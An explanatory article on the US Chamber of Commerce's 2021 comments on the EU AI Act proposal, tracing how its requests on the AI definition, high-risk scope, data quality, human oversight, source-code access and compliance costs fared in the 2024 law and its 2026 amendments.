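# The US Chamber of Commerce's 2021 Comments on the EU AI Act and What Became of Them

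## The Commission's proposal and the Chamber's reply

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, published the first draft on 21 April 2021 and invited comments. The US Chamber of Commerce (the Chamber), a business lobby based in Washington, replied with a ten-page paper dated 6 August 2021. The Chamber liked the draft's basic design and asked for about a dozen changes.

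Some of those changes, or something close to them, are now law. The Chamber may not have caused them, since many other organisations asked for the same things, and the governments and parliamentarians who rewrote the draft had their own reasons. For each request, whether the law moved towards it and whether the Chamber caused the move are therefore separate questions.

### What the Commission proposed

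The draft was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which lawyers usually cite as COM(2021) 206. Its main idea was that the rules for an AI system should depend on how much harm its use could do. The draft based this on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the maker describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For example, it left text-sorting software alone when the purpose was filtering spam but regulated the same kind of software heavily when the purpose was screening job applications.

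A few uses were to be illegal. Article 5 listed four:

- manipulating people with subliminal techniques in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting weaknesses that come from a group's age or disability, again in a way likely to cause such harm;
- "social scoring" by public authorities, where a rating of someone's trustworthiness leads to unjustified bad treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting;
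- police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public places, for example live facial recognition on street cameras.

The ban on live facial recognition still let police use it where strictly necessary to look for victims of crime (including missing children), to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state had to allow this in national law, and a judge or an independent authority had to approve each use. In an emergency, police could start using it and seek approval afterwards.

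The next category below the bans was "high-risk" systems, which had to meet a list of requirements before companies could sell them. A system could fall into this category in two ways.

One way for an AI system to count as high-risk was through existing EU product safety law. Annex II of the draft listed this legislation, which covers machinery, toys, medical devices and other goods. An AI system was high-risk if it was itself such a product or a "safety component" of one, and if the product already needed a check by an outside body before sale. A safety component is a part that serves a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the draft, gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The draft would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own older style of legislation.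 The EU would only have to take the draft's requirements into account when writing later rules for those sectors.

The other way was through Annex III, a list of uses that mostly threaten people's rights more than their physical safety. Schaake (2021), in *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief for Stanford University, set out its eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation;
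- critical infrastructure;
- education and vocational training;
- employment and the management of workers;
- access to essential services, including credit;
- law enforcement;
- migration, asylum and border control;
- justice and democratic processes.

Within each area, the annex listed specific uses, such as scoring exams. Article 6 of the draft classified every listed use as high-risk, even if the system played only a minor part in a decision. The Commission could later add uses by itself, but only within the eight areas and only if they posed at least as much risk as those already listed.

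Most of the duties fell on the "provider", the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Take a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants. Before the first sale it would have to:

- run a risk management process that continues for the whole life of the system;
- train and test the software on data that met set quality criteria;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
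- give customers instructions clear enough for them to interpret the results;
- design the system so that a person could oversee it, overrule it and stop it;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system, with written procedures for all of this.

The system would then need a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. The provider of the job-ranking software would do this check itself, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark used on other European goods, and register the system in a public EU database. After the sale, the provider would have to monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents, and correct, withdraw or recall a system that broke the rules. Its customers, whom the draft called "users" and the final law calls "deployers", would have lighter duties.

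Under the proposal, providers of Annex III systems would generally assess their own compliance, with remote biometric identification as the main exception. AI in regulated products would go through whatever outside check the product law already required. The European Commission defended this split partly on the grounds that few people yet had the expertise to audit AI.

Transparency duties would apply to a few kinds of system, whatever their risk category. People would have to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits, and when an image, recording or video was a "deepfake". All other systems would face no new obligations, only voluntary codes of conduct. The European Parliament summary placed the vast majority of AI systems in this group and gave video games and spam filters as examples.

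National regulators, called market surveillance authorities, would enforce the rules. A new European Artificial Intelligence Board, with members from the national authorities and the Commission, would advise the regulators and help coordinate their work.

### The Chamber, and the other American chamber

The Chamber calls itself the largest business advocacy organisation in the world. In *U.S. Chamber Consultation Response AI Regulation a pro innovation approach* (2023), a reply to the British government, it claimed to represent more than three million enterprises of all sizes and sectors. In its comments on the AI Act, it was speaking for banks and manufacturers that use AI as well as for the technology companies that sell it, and several of its requests make more sense with the banks and manufacturers in mind.

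The Chamber is separate from the American Chamber of Commerce to the European Union (AmCham EU), a Brussels association of American companies that do business in Europe. AmCham EU has over 160 members, according to its *About us* page. The two jointly commission an annual study of the transatlantic economy, but they have separate entries in the EU's lobbying register and filed separate positions on the Act. AmCham EU's *AI Act updated position* (2022) mentions a first paper in July 2021, a few weeks before the Chamber's, and a later set of proposed amendments. The two bodies wanted many of the same things, but evidence that AmCham EU persuaded someone in Brussels doesn't show that the Chamber did.

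In September 2019, well before the draft appeared, the Chamber published ten AI principles it had written with more than 50 of its member companies. *U.S. Chamber Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) already contains much of what the Chamber would tell the Commission two years later. The Chamber argued that governments should regulate according to risk, use case by use case. It also wanted them to look first to existing laws, rely on international standards, and never force companies to hand over source code, algorithms or data sets. The 2021 comments reprint the headings of all ten principles near the start.

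The Chamber had also responded to an earlier Commission consultation, which followed the publication of a White Paper in February 2020 and ran until June. The White Paper was a discussion document that suggested special rules for high-risk AI. Razis (2020), then a director at the Chamber, summarised the Chamber's response in a post that put a stable regulatory environment and continued investment first.

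The Chamber's White Paper reply was one of 1,215 contributions counted by the European Commission, 352 of them from companies and business organisations. Most respondents favoured a risk-based approach, and stakeholders mostly wanted a narrow and precise definition of AI. Among those with a view on enforcement, more than half preferred self-assessment before sale combined with official checks afterwards. So two of the things the Chamber would praise in 2021, the risk-based design and self-assessment, were already popular in 2020. The Chamber correctly says in its 2021 comments that it had called for the risk-based framework in its White Paper reply, but hundreds of other respondents could have said much the same.

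### The feedback round

After publishing the draft, the Commission invited feedback from anyone through its website. *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021), a client notice from the law firm Cooley, said the Commission would publish every response and summarise them all for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member state governments. The notice gave the deadline as 22 June 2021, but the feedback period stayed open until 6 August, the date on the Chamber's paper.

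By then 304 responses had come in, according to Kirk, Righini and colleagues (2021), in *European Commission Outlines Proposed Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. That was far fewer than the White Paper had drawn, though Tech Monitor, a technology news site, called it "far more than other tech bills". It also reported that Huawei, IBM and the British trade body TechUK all thought the definition of AI was too broad, and that TechUK thought the same of the high-risk category. Both objections were also among the Chamber's main points.

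### The ten pages

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) opens with a page or so about the Chamber and its principles. It then covers, in order, transatlantic cooperation, the definition of AI, the high-risk category, data requirements, technology neutrality, regulators' access to company secrets, conformity assessment, overlap with existing sector rules, differences between national regulators, and fines. For most points, the Chamber says what it dislikes and roughly what it would prefer, but it doesn't propose line-by-line amendments.

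The Chamber "commends" the Commission for its risk-based and proportionate framework and welcomes its "limited and narrow list" of high-risk applications. It supports the exceptions for police use of live facial recognition, and it agrees that products that already go through a safety check should not face another one for their AI. It also praises the Commission "for using self-assessments for the most high-risk AI systems". It presumably meant "for most high-risk AI systems", because remote biometric identification was the case where the draft called for an outside check.

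Its requests were these:

| Subject | What the Chamber asked for |
|---|---|
| Transatlantic cooperation | Tell EU and national authorities to hold talks with democratic partners such as the United States on compatible rules; keep technical standards in line with world trade law |
| Definition of AI | Narrow it, so that ordinary statistical and optimisation software falls outside; make autonomy part of it |
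| General-purpose tools | Put the high-risk duties on the user who turns such a tool into a high-risk system |
| High-risk category | Limit it to AI that makes explicit recommendations or decisions; clarify "safety component"; let sector regulators judge products case by case |
| Data quality | Rethink the demand that data sets be "complete" and "free of errors" |
| Human oversight | Do not require it in finished products that already need approval under other EU laws |
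| Technology neutrality | Regulate outcomes, whatever technique produces them |
| Access to data and source code | Remove regulators' right of access; failing that, confine it to the gravest cases and leave source code out |
| Conformity assessment | Build on existing schemes; keep certification voluntary; consider alternatives to outside assessors |
| Sector overlap | Let firms under equivalent rules, such as those in wholesale finance, comply through those rules |
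| Supervision | Divide it by subject matter; make the Board's opinions binding on national authorities |
| Fines | Calculate them from EU revenue instead of worldwide turnover |

Most of the Chamber's requests would have reduced the burden on companies. The request about supervision was different because binding opinions would have given the Board more power than the Commission had proposed. The Chamber wanted one set of rules across the EU and was willing to accept a stronger central body to get it.

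The Chamber praises the high-risk list as narrow but also asks for a narrower category. These positions are in some tension, though it seems to have regarded the list as a good start with loosely drawn boundaries. Its bluntest criticisms are of the data requirements, which it calls "technically infeasible", and the "extraordinary penalties". Even so, it accepts throughout that there will be an AI Act and closes by offering to keep talking.

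### From draft to law

The Commission proposes EU laws, but the Parliament and the Council must both approve the same text, so each first settled its own version. The Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a "general approach", on 6 December 2022, and the Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023.

The trilogues came next, in which negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, with the Commission taking part, work out a single text. ESBA's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a leaflet from a small-business association, fairly describes this as the stage where the final details are settled, though some of those details were major in the case of the AI Act. The meetings are private, so anyone trying to trace a phrase in the final law to a particular lobbyist has to work mostly from the texts before and after, plus whatever leaked.

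The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8–9 December 2023. The formal steps took another seven months. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, the Council followed on 21 May, and the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July (European Sources Online, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

Two years later, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed several provisions and postponed the high-risk rules. The *Article 6* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu now gives starting dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The heaviest duties that the Chamber wrote about in 2021 therefore do not yet apply.

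The Chamber's comments cite the 2021 draft, and legislators renumbered much of it, so the article numbers in the comments may not match those in the current law. Article 6 still contains the test for high-risk systems and Annex III still lists the sensitive uses, but the product laws have moved from Annex II to Annex I. In the draft, Annex I listed the programming techniques that counted as AI. The final law also has a chapter on general-purpose AI models (European Parliament, 2025), which had no counterpart in the draft.

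## Which software and which uses the law covers

A company faces the AI Act's heaviest duties only if its software counts as an "AI system" and the software's intended use counts as high-risk. The Chamber wanted to narrow both categories.

### The definition of AI

Article 3(1) of the 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software "developed with one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" that could generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people had set. EU governments were still commenting on this wording in November 2021, in Council working papers such as *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021). Annex I contained three groups of techniques:

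- machine learning, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from facts and rules that specialists have written down;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the definition's inclusion of statistical and optimisation methods. It argued that many industries had used these methods for years and that people generally did not think of them as AI. It added that the EU would have to keep updating such a broad definition as new techniques appeared. The Chamber also wanted the definition to mention "autonomy", since the draft's preamble already described AI systems as having varying levels of it. Other business groups and the US government also complained that the definition was too broad.

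Suppose a parcel company plans its delivery rounds with ordinary optimisation software. The program takes the day's addresses and a table of driving times, tries many routes, and recommends the quickest one it finds. It does not learn from data. Under the 2021 proposal it would still have been an AI system, because it uses an optimisation method and produces a recommendation. That label would have brought the company few obligations, since route planning was not on the high-risk list. It would have mattered much more to a bank that scored loan applicants with a simple statistical formula, because credit scoring was on the list.

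The Council's general approach of December 2022 deleted Annex I. An AI system now had to have "elements of autonomy" and infer how to reach its objectives, using machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The governments also added a recital, a paragraph in the preamble that explains the articles, to exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people. The parcel company could have argued from these changes that the law did not cover its route planner, but the argument might have failed because other recitals still gave search and optimisation as examples of the techniques that counted.

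In June 2023 the Parliament took most of the wording for its definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members include the United States and most EU countries. The definition covered any machine-based system that operates with varying levels of autonomy and generates outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that influence its surroundings. It listed no techniques and did not require the system to infer anything. It included the word "autonomy", which the Chamber wanted, but it would probably have covered the route planner again, because the planner chooses a route without a person directing each step.

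The final definition draws on both versions. Article 3(1), as archived in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), defines an AI system as one that has some level of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system may adapt after release, but it doesn't have to. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023, shortly before the trilogues ended. *Recital 12*, part of the preamble and available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that inference goes beyond "basic data processing". It also keeps the Council's exclusion for systems that run on rules written solely by people.

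The autonomy half of the Chamber's request did less to narrow which software the law covers. The law accepts "varying levels" of autonomy, so even a little is enough. Most of the narrowing comes from the requirement that the software infer.

A route planner that always sends the van to the nearest remaining address is outside the final law, because people wrote the whole rule. The parcel company's program is harder to classify, because engineers wrote the search method but not the route. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude well-established optimisation methods that do no more than basic data processing, which supports treating the program as outside the law. If the company added a model that learned driving times from past deliveries, the planner would probably be an AI system.

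The 2026 amendments did not change Article 3(1), but they added Annex XIV, a list of codes for the types of AI an outside assessor is competent to check. One code includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation", so optimisation software has no blanket exemption. The Chamber could not easily have asked for such an exemption, because elsewhere in its comments it wanted the law to regulate outcomes regardless of technique.

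### The high-risk list and its exceptions

The 2021 proposal classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. The Chamber wanted to limit the category to AI that makes "explicit recommendations or decisions", which would have excluded "support systems" and systems that relate to a high-risk activity but do not affect fundamental rights.

Some recruitment tools convert CVs into a standard layout so that recruiters can read them more easily, and others score applicants and show the recruiter the top five. The 2021 proposal would probably have made both kinds high-risk, because Annex III covered recruitment software in broad terms. The Chamber's test would have made only the ranking tools high-risk.

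The Council's general approach exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk. The CV converter would easily have qualified, but the ranking tool would not have, because its purpose is to influence who gets an interview.

The Parliament preferred a direct test of risk, under which a listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify the regulator, which would then have had three months to object. This test was more open-ended than the Council's. The maker of the ranking tool could have argued that its product was fair and well tested, though a regulator might not have agreed.

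The negotiators kept the Parliament's phrase about significant risk but tied it to specific kinds of task. Under the final Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system if the system is meant to do any one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
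- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for one of these exemptions. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work.

A provider that uses an exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system, show the document to regulators if they ask, and register the system in the EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration duty. The legislators kept it in the 2026 amendments but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system.

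Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), converting file formats or sorting degrees into standard categories for recruitment can count as preparatory work. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even when recruiters are free to ignore it, because its scores are a main input to their decision. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself exempt a tool. Human involvement matters only where it helps to show that the software's own task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished work.

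Under the draft, delivery software that assigns jobs according to who is nearest should generally not be high-risk. The parcel company's software would be high-risk if it withheld delivery slots from couriers who were slow to respond or often turned down work, because the company would then be allocating work based on individual behaviour.

The Commission draws the line for preparatory tasks close to where the Chamber did. A system that produces "a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case" cannot use the exemption for preparatory tasks, while one that supplies general background, such as the relevant legal provisions, may. But the filter in the final law is narrower than the Chamber's request in several ways.

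The profiling rule can keep a tool in the high-risk category even if it makes no recommendations. One of the Commission's examples is software that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It would otherwise fit the exemption for detecting patterns, but it remains high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. A similar tool that audits past decisions using anonymised data can be exempt.

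Software can also influence a decision without making an explicit recommendation. The Commission would exempt a tool that sorts the documents in a visa application into fixed folders, but not one that also labels some of them "useful" and others "less useful". The Chamber might well have called both tools support systems. The Commission would also assess linked tools as a whole. A component that is harmless by itself would lose its exemption if it were part of a larger system, such as a group of AI agents, that materially influences the decision.

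Under the Act, the provider must justify an exemption. Under the Chamber's wording, a support tool would have been outside the category, and its provider would have had nothing to document or register.

These examples are still provisional. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish its guidelines by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and released a draft on 19 May, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance software company, gives 23 July as the extended deadline for comments and the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final version. The final version will not be binding either. The European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

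### Safety components and product law

The Article 6(3) exemptions do not apply to AI in regulated products, where the classification often depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The Chamber warned in 2021 that this term's definition would create legal uncertainty. The draft did not define "safety function", and neither did the 2024 law, which kept the definition of "safety component" almost unchanged.

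Two years later, legislators accepted in the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) that the definition lacked "the necessary clarity" and could make too many systems high-risk. Under the amended Article 3(14), a part serves a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A new Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

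Suppose a lift has two AI systems. One groups passengers by destination to shorten waiting times, and the other checks that the doorway is clear before the doors close. The door system is plainly a safety component, while the grouping system should now fall outside that category. But Article 6(1b) also covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. If a fault in the grouping software could make the lift move with its doors open, the software would be covered even if the manufacturer called it a convenience feature.

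This is much closer to the clarification the Chamber wanted, though it took until 2026. The Chamber also wanted sector regulators to decide, product by product, whether the high-risk requirements should apply, but the legislators did not adopt that as a general model.

The 2024 Act still regulates AI in cars, aircraft and the similar sectors listed in Section B of Annex I mainly through those sectors' own rules. Makers of toys, lifts, medical devices and the other products in Section A must meet the requirements of both the Act and the existing product law. Article 8(2) lets them combine the Act's testing, reporting and documentation with what the product law already requires, which reduces duplicate paperwork.

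The 2026 amendments go further by adding Article 2(13), which allows the EU to limit particular AI Act duties where a Section A product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission must work out the details by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. Until then, manufacturers will not know which duties they can drop.

Machinery has moved entirely from Section A to Section B. Machine makers will now mainly deal with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which the Commission must amend to include health and safety requirements for high-risk AI. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's, offer a consistent level of protection, and apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots may therefore have only one main law to follow, but its requirements are unlikely to be much lighter.

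### Banks and "substituted compliance"

The Chamber's most specific proposal on overlap was "substituted compliance", under which a firm could satisfy the AI Act by following equivalent rules in its sector. Its example was wholesale finance, where firms already had rules on matters such as model risk, outsourcing and internal governance.

The 2024 law does some of this for financial institutions. They can meet most of the duty to run a quality management system by following the governance rules in EU financial law. They can keep their AI records with their other regulatory records, and their usual financial supervisor will generally enforce the Act against them. They must still follow the Act's own rules on managing risks, monitoring systems after release, reporting serious incidents, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The 2021 proposal already contained much of this arrangement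 for banks, and legislators extended it to other financial firms with similar governance rules, including insurers.

Wholesale firms may benefit more from the limits of the high-risk list. Its entry on credit scoring covers individuals, so the Commission's draft guidelines leave out software that assesses only the creditworthiness of companies. They would still be using high-risk AI if they bought software to rank job applicants. Article 2(13) will not help them with that software because it covers AI in regulated products, not Annex III systems.

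### When the high-risk rules start

The 2024 law set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The 2026 amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators made the change mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The Chamber's 2021 comments had not asked for a delay.

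The new dates also affect which systems the law covers, because a system already on the market when the rules start stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If even one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A company that launched CV-ranking software in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. If it intended the software for public authorities, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

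### Live facial recognition by police

The Chamber welcomed the proposal's narrow exceptions for police use of live facial recognition, arguing that safeguards such as human review and judicial supervision could control the risks. The Parliament voted in 2023 to remove the exceptions and ban the practice in public places outright. The governments wanted to keep the exceptions, which remained in the text after the trilogues.

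In the final Article 5, the exception for victims now names abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, and police may look for missing people of any age. When they look for suspects, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the 2021 draft, which used a longer list of crimes.

Police who start without approval in an emergency must now request it within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and report each use to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Countries that allow the practice may set stricter limits.

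## Duties on companies and powers of regulators

The provider of a high-risk system must meet the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and record-keeping, and regulators can look at much of the work behind the system. The Chamber thought that the duties would cost too much, that some were impossible to meet as written, and that regulators would see too much of that work.

### The two cost figures

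The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that a business would need "as much as €400,000" to set up the quality management system the Act requires. It added that the Act would "eat up as much as 17 percent of AI investment in Europe".

Both numbers derive from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission paid for and the Brussels think tank CEPS led. The Chamber cited this study for the first number. For the second it cited *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), which the Center for Data Innovation had published eleven days earlier. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. Haataja and Bryson, who reviewed both cost analyses, call the Center a "high-profile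 US lobbyist".

To get to 17 percent, Renda and colleagues imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They then estimated what five requirements would add each year:

- training data: €2,763;
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390;
- information for users: €3,627;
- human oversight: €7,764;
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733.

For a company that does none of this work already, the total cost is €29,277, or about 17 percent of €170,000. Renda and colleagues expected ordinary good practice and experience to cover more than a third of that by 2025, which brought the cost down to €18,629, or 11 percent. They also assumed that only one AI system in ten would be high-risk.

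On those assumptions, the five requirements would cost about 1.7 percent of Europe's AI investment, or 1.1 percent after excluding the cost of what firms would do anyway. Outside certification would roughly double the 1.1 percent figure if every high-risk system needed it, but the 2021 proposal did not require it for most Annex III systems.

The Center applied the 17 percent to all AI spending. Mueller announced the result in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The study's highest yearly estimates for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion, but only in the version that covers every AI system in the EU and ignores existing good practice. Counting only high-risk systems and allowing for existing practice, the total for the same years is €2.4 billion before certification. The Center had some excuse, because the study's own conclusion loosely describes the cost as 17 percent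 of total AI investment.

The €400,000 figure rests mostly on interviews with one expert, Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips who knew the cost of complying with the EU's medical device rules. Cobbaert described a firm with 100 employees and no quality management system that launches one product. It would face one-off costs of €193,000 to €330,050 and yearly costs of €71,400, for a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450. The Chamber presented the top of that range as the cost of setting up a quality management system, but that figure also includes a year's running costs and the paperwork for the product.

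Cobbaert's firm also pays outside auditors and reviewers, as medical device makers do. Their fees make up roughly €77,000 to €114,000 of the first-year total. A provider that could assess its own system would avoid much of this expense. A firm that already had a quality management system would also pay less, with one-off costs of €117,750 to €174,800.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, the study team's public reply, appeared on 24 September 2021, seven weeks after the Chamber filed its comments. It criticised the Center without mentioning the Chamber. CEPS wrote that the €31 billion estimate "grossly exaggerates" the cost, since most AI is not high-risk and few firms would start from nothing. The Center had also counted about 35 percent of sectors, by value, as high-risk. CEPS pointed out that the draft listed only particular uses within a sector as high-risk, such as software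 that assesses students.

CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. It suggested that the Center had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400, but the study itself gives the total as €401,450.

Mueller had defended the Center's numbers before the reply came out. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), he argued that the dispute depended on what fraction of AI systems would be high-risk. This was reasonable, because nobody knew the fraction in 2021, though the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent. Mueller also counted the cost of a quality management system. Commission staff called including this cost "misleading" because most AI companies already had such a system.

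The study's estimate could also have been too low. Renda and colleagues left out legal advice, which they found could cost €250 to €1,600 an hour, and priced in-house labour at €32 an hour, which most of the experts at their workshop thought too little for AI specialists. So the 17 percent is a fair rough estimate for an unprepared company with a high-risk system, but a poor one for European AI investment as a whole.

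Legislators have since reduced the burden on smaller firms. The 2024 law let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, run a simplified quality management system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this to all small and medium-sized enterprises that have no partner or linked companies. Cobbaert's 100-person firm could therefore qualify, though the Commission still has to write guidelines on which elements firms may simplify.

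### "Complete" and "free of errors"

Article 10 of the 2021 proposal required data sets for training, validation and testing to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The Chamber called this technically infeasible. It argued that no data set is complete and that people who label data by hand will disagree about borderline cases. It also said that some of the most promising methods learn from data sets too large for anyone to check by hand, and that a good system can be accurate even when its data contain errors.

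Read literally, the draft would have put the provider of a CV-ranking tool in breach if one CV in its training data had the wrong job title. The Commission probably did not intend this, since under a recital in the same draft, data needed only to be "sufficiently" relevant, representative, error-free and complete for the system's purpose. A company facing a large fine would still not want to depend on that recital to excuse an error.

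Both legislatures softened the article. The Council's general approach added "to the best extent possible" before the requirements that data be free of errors and complete. The Parliament wanted data "appropriately vetted for errors" and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The final Article 10(3) combines the two by requiring data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose.

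The provider of the CV-ranking tool can now have some wrong job titles in its data, but it must be able to show that it looked for errors and corrected what it reasonably could. It also needs enough data about the kinds of people who will apply. If the tool is for hiring nurses in Spain, gaps in the data on French engineers should not matter.

The final article is stricter on bias than the draft. The 2021 draft required providers to examine their data for possible biases. The 2024 law also requires them to take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate any biases they find that could harm health and safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

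Testing for bias can require sensitive data, since a company can hardly tell whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority without knowing which applicants belong to it. The law lets providers use such data if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it, under the same safeguards, to deployers and to providers of AI that is not high-risk.

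### Human oversight

Article 14 of the draft required providers to build systems so that the people overseeing them could "fully understand" the systems' capacities and limitations. The Chamber considered this unreasonable, and for modern machine learning it was, because even the engineers who train a large neural network cannot fully explain how it reaches its results.

The Council's text deleted "fully", and the Parliament's used "sufficiently understand". The final Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. For a CV-ranking tool, the provider might have to tell recruiters that its scores are unreliable for applicants with long career breaks, and show them how to spot and override a bad score. It would not have to explain every calculation. The employer must choose overseers with the necessary competence,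 training and authority.

The Chamber also wanted to remove the human oversight requirement from finished products that already need approval under other EU laws, citing "concerns regarding human accuracy." It seems to have meant that people make mistakes too, so adding a person does not always make a machine safer. It proposed keeping human oversight during training, with evidence going to the sector's regulator.

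The legislators did not accept this. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI in medical devices, lifts and other products under Section A of Annex I, although the Commission may now limit it where product law protects people at least as well.

The article nevertheless does not apply directly to the Chamber's two examples, motor vehicles and machinery, because both now fall under Section B. The machinery rules will still have to reflect the human oversight requirement.

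### Data sets and source code

Article 64 of the 2021 proposal gave market surveillance authorities "full access" to a provider's training, validation and testing data. It also gave them access to source code, but only if they made a reasoned request and needed the code to assess whether a high-risk system met the requirements. A separate article required authorities to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code.

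The Chamber described the conditions for regulators' access to source code as "similarly broad" to those for data and complained of missing safeguards. This made the draft look worse than it was, but the Chamber's concern about security was serious. It argued that regulators holding valuable code and data would attract hackers, citing a recent attack on the European Medicines Agency, and that some companies might stay out of the EU market to avoid the risk. The Chamber wanted regulators to test what a system does rather than examine its inputs.

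If the EU insisted on access, the Chamber wanted it limited to the most serious threats to public safety and national security, and even then it wanted source code excluded. Authorities would have to keep their requests narrow, make no copies, and destroy the material as soon as possible.

The Council kept access to source code but made it a last resort. The Parliament dropped the reference to source code and instead gave authorities access to "training and trained models" and their parameters, after other reasonable checks had failed. This might have revealed more about machine learning systems, because much of their behaviour depends on parameters learned in training. The negotiators chose the Council's version.

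Suppose a market surveillance authority receives complaints that a CV-ranking tool gives women lower scores. Under the final law, in the European Commission's *Article 74*, it would proceed roughly like this:

1. It asks for the documentation and the data sets. Article 74(12) gives it full access to both, where relevant and limited to what it needs for its task. It may use a remote connection, subject to security safeguards.
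2. It tests the tool, for instance with pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compares the results with the provider's documents.
3. If this settles the question, the authority has no right to the code. Under Article 74(13) it must first have exhausted testing, auditing and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient.
4. It then sends the provider a reasoned request. This has to show that the authority needs the code to judge whether the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
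5. Once it has the code, Article 78 requires it to keep the code confidential, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and delete it when it no longer needs it. The same article allows authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary.

Article 74(13) does not require a threat to public safety or national security, so suspected discrimination in hiring could be enough for an authority to get access to source code. The Chamber failed to get source code excluded and has repeated the complaint in later letters, but much of its fallback list is in the law. The data sets have much weaker protection, because an authority can ask for them without trying anything else first.

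Article 74 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. Authorities' power to check the code will have little use until December 2027 at the earliest, because the requirements they would check it against do not start before then.

### Checks before sale

The Chamber praised the draft for letting most providers assess their own systems, and the final Act kept this approach. Providers of systems in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including employment, education and credit, check their own compliance. The Commission can change this through delegated acts, as it could have under the draft.

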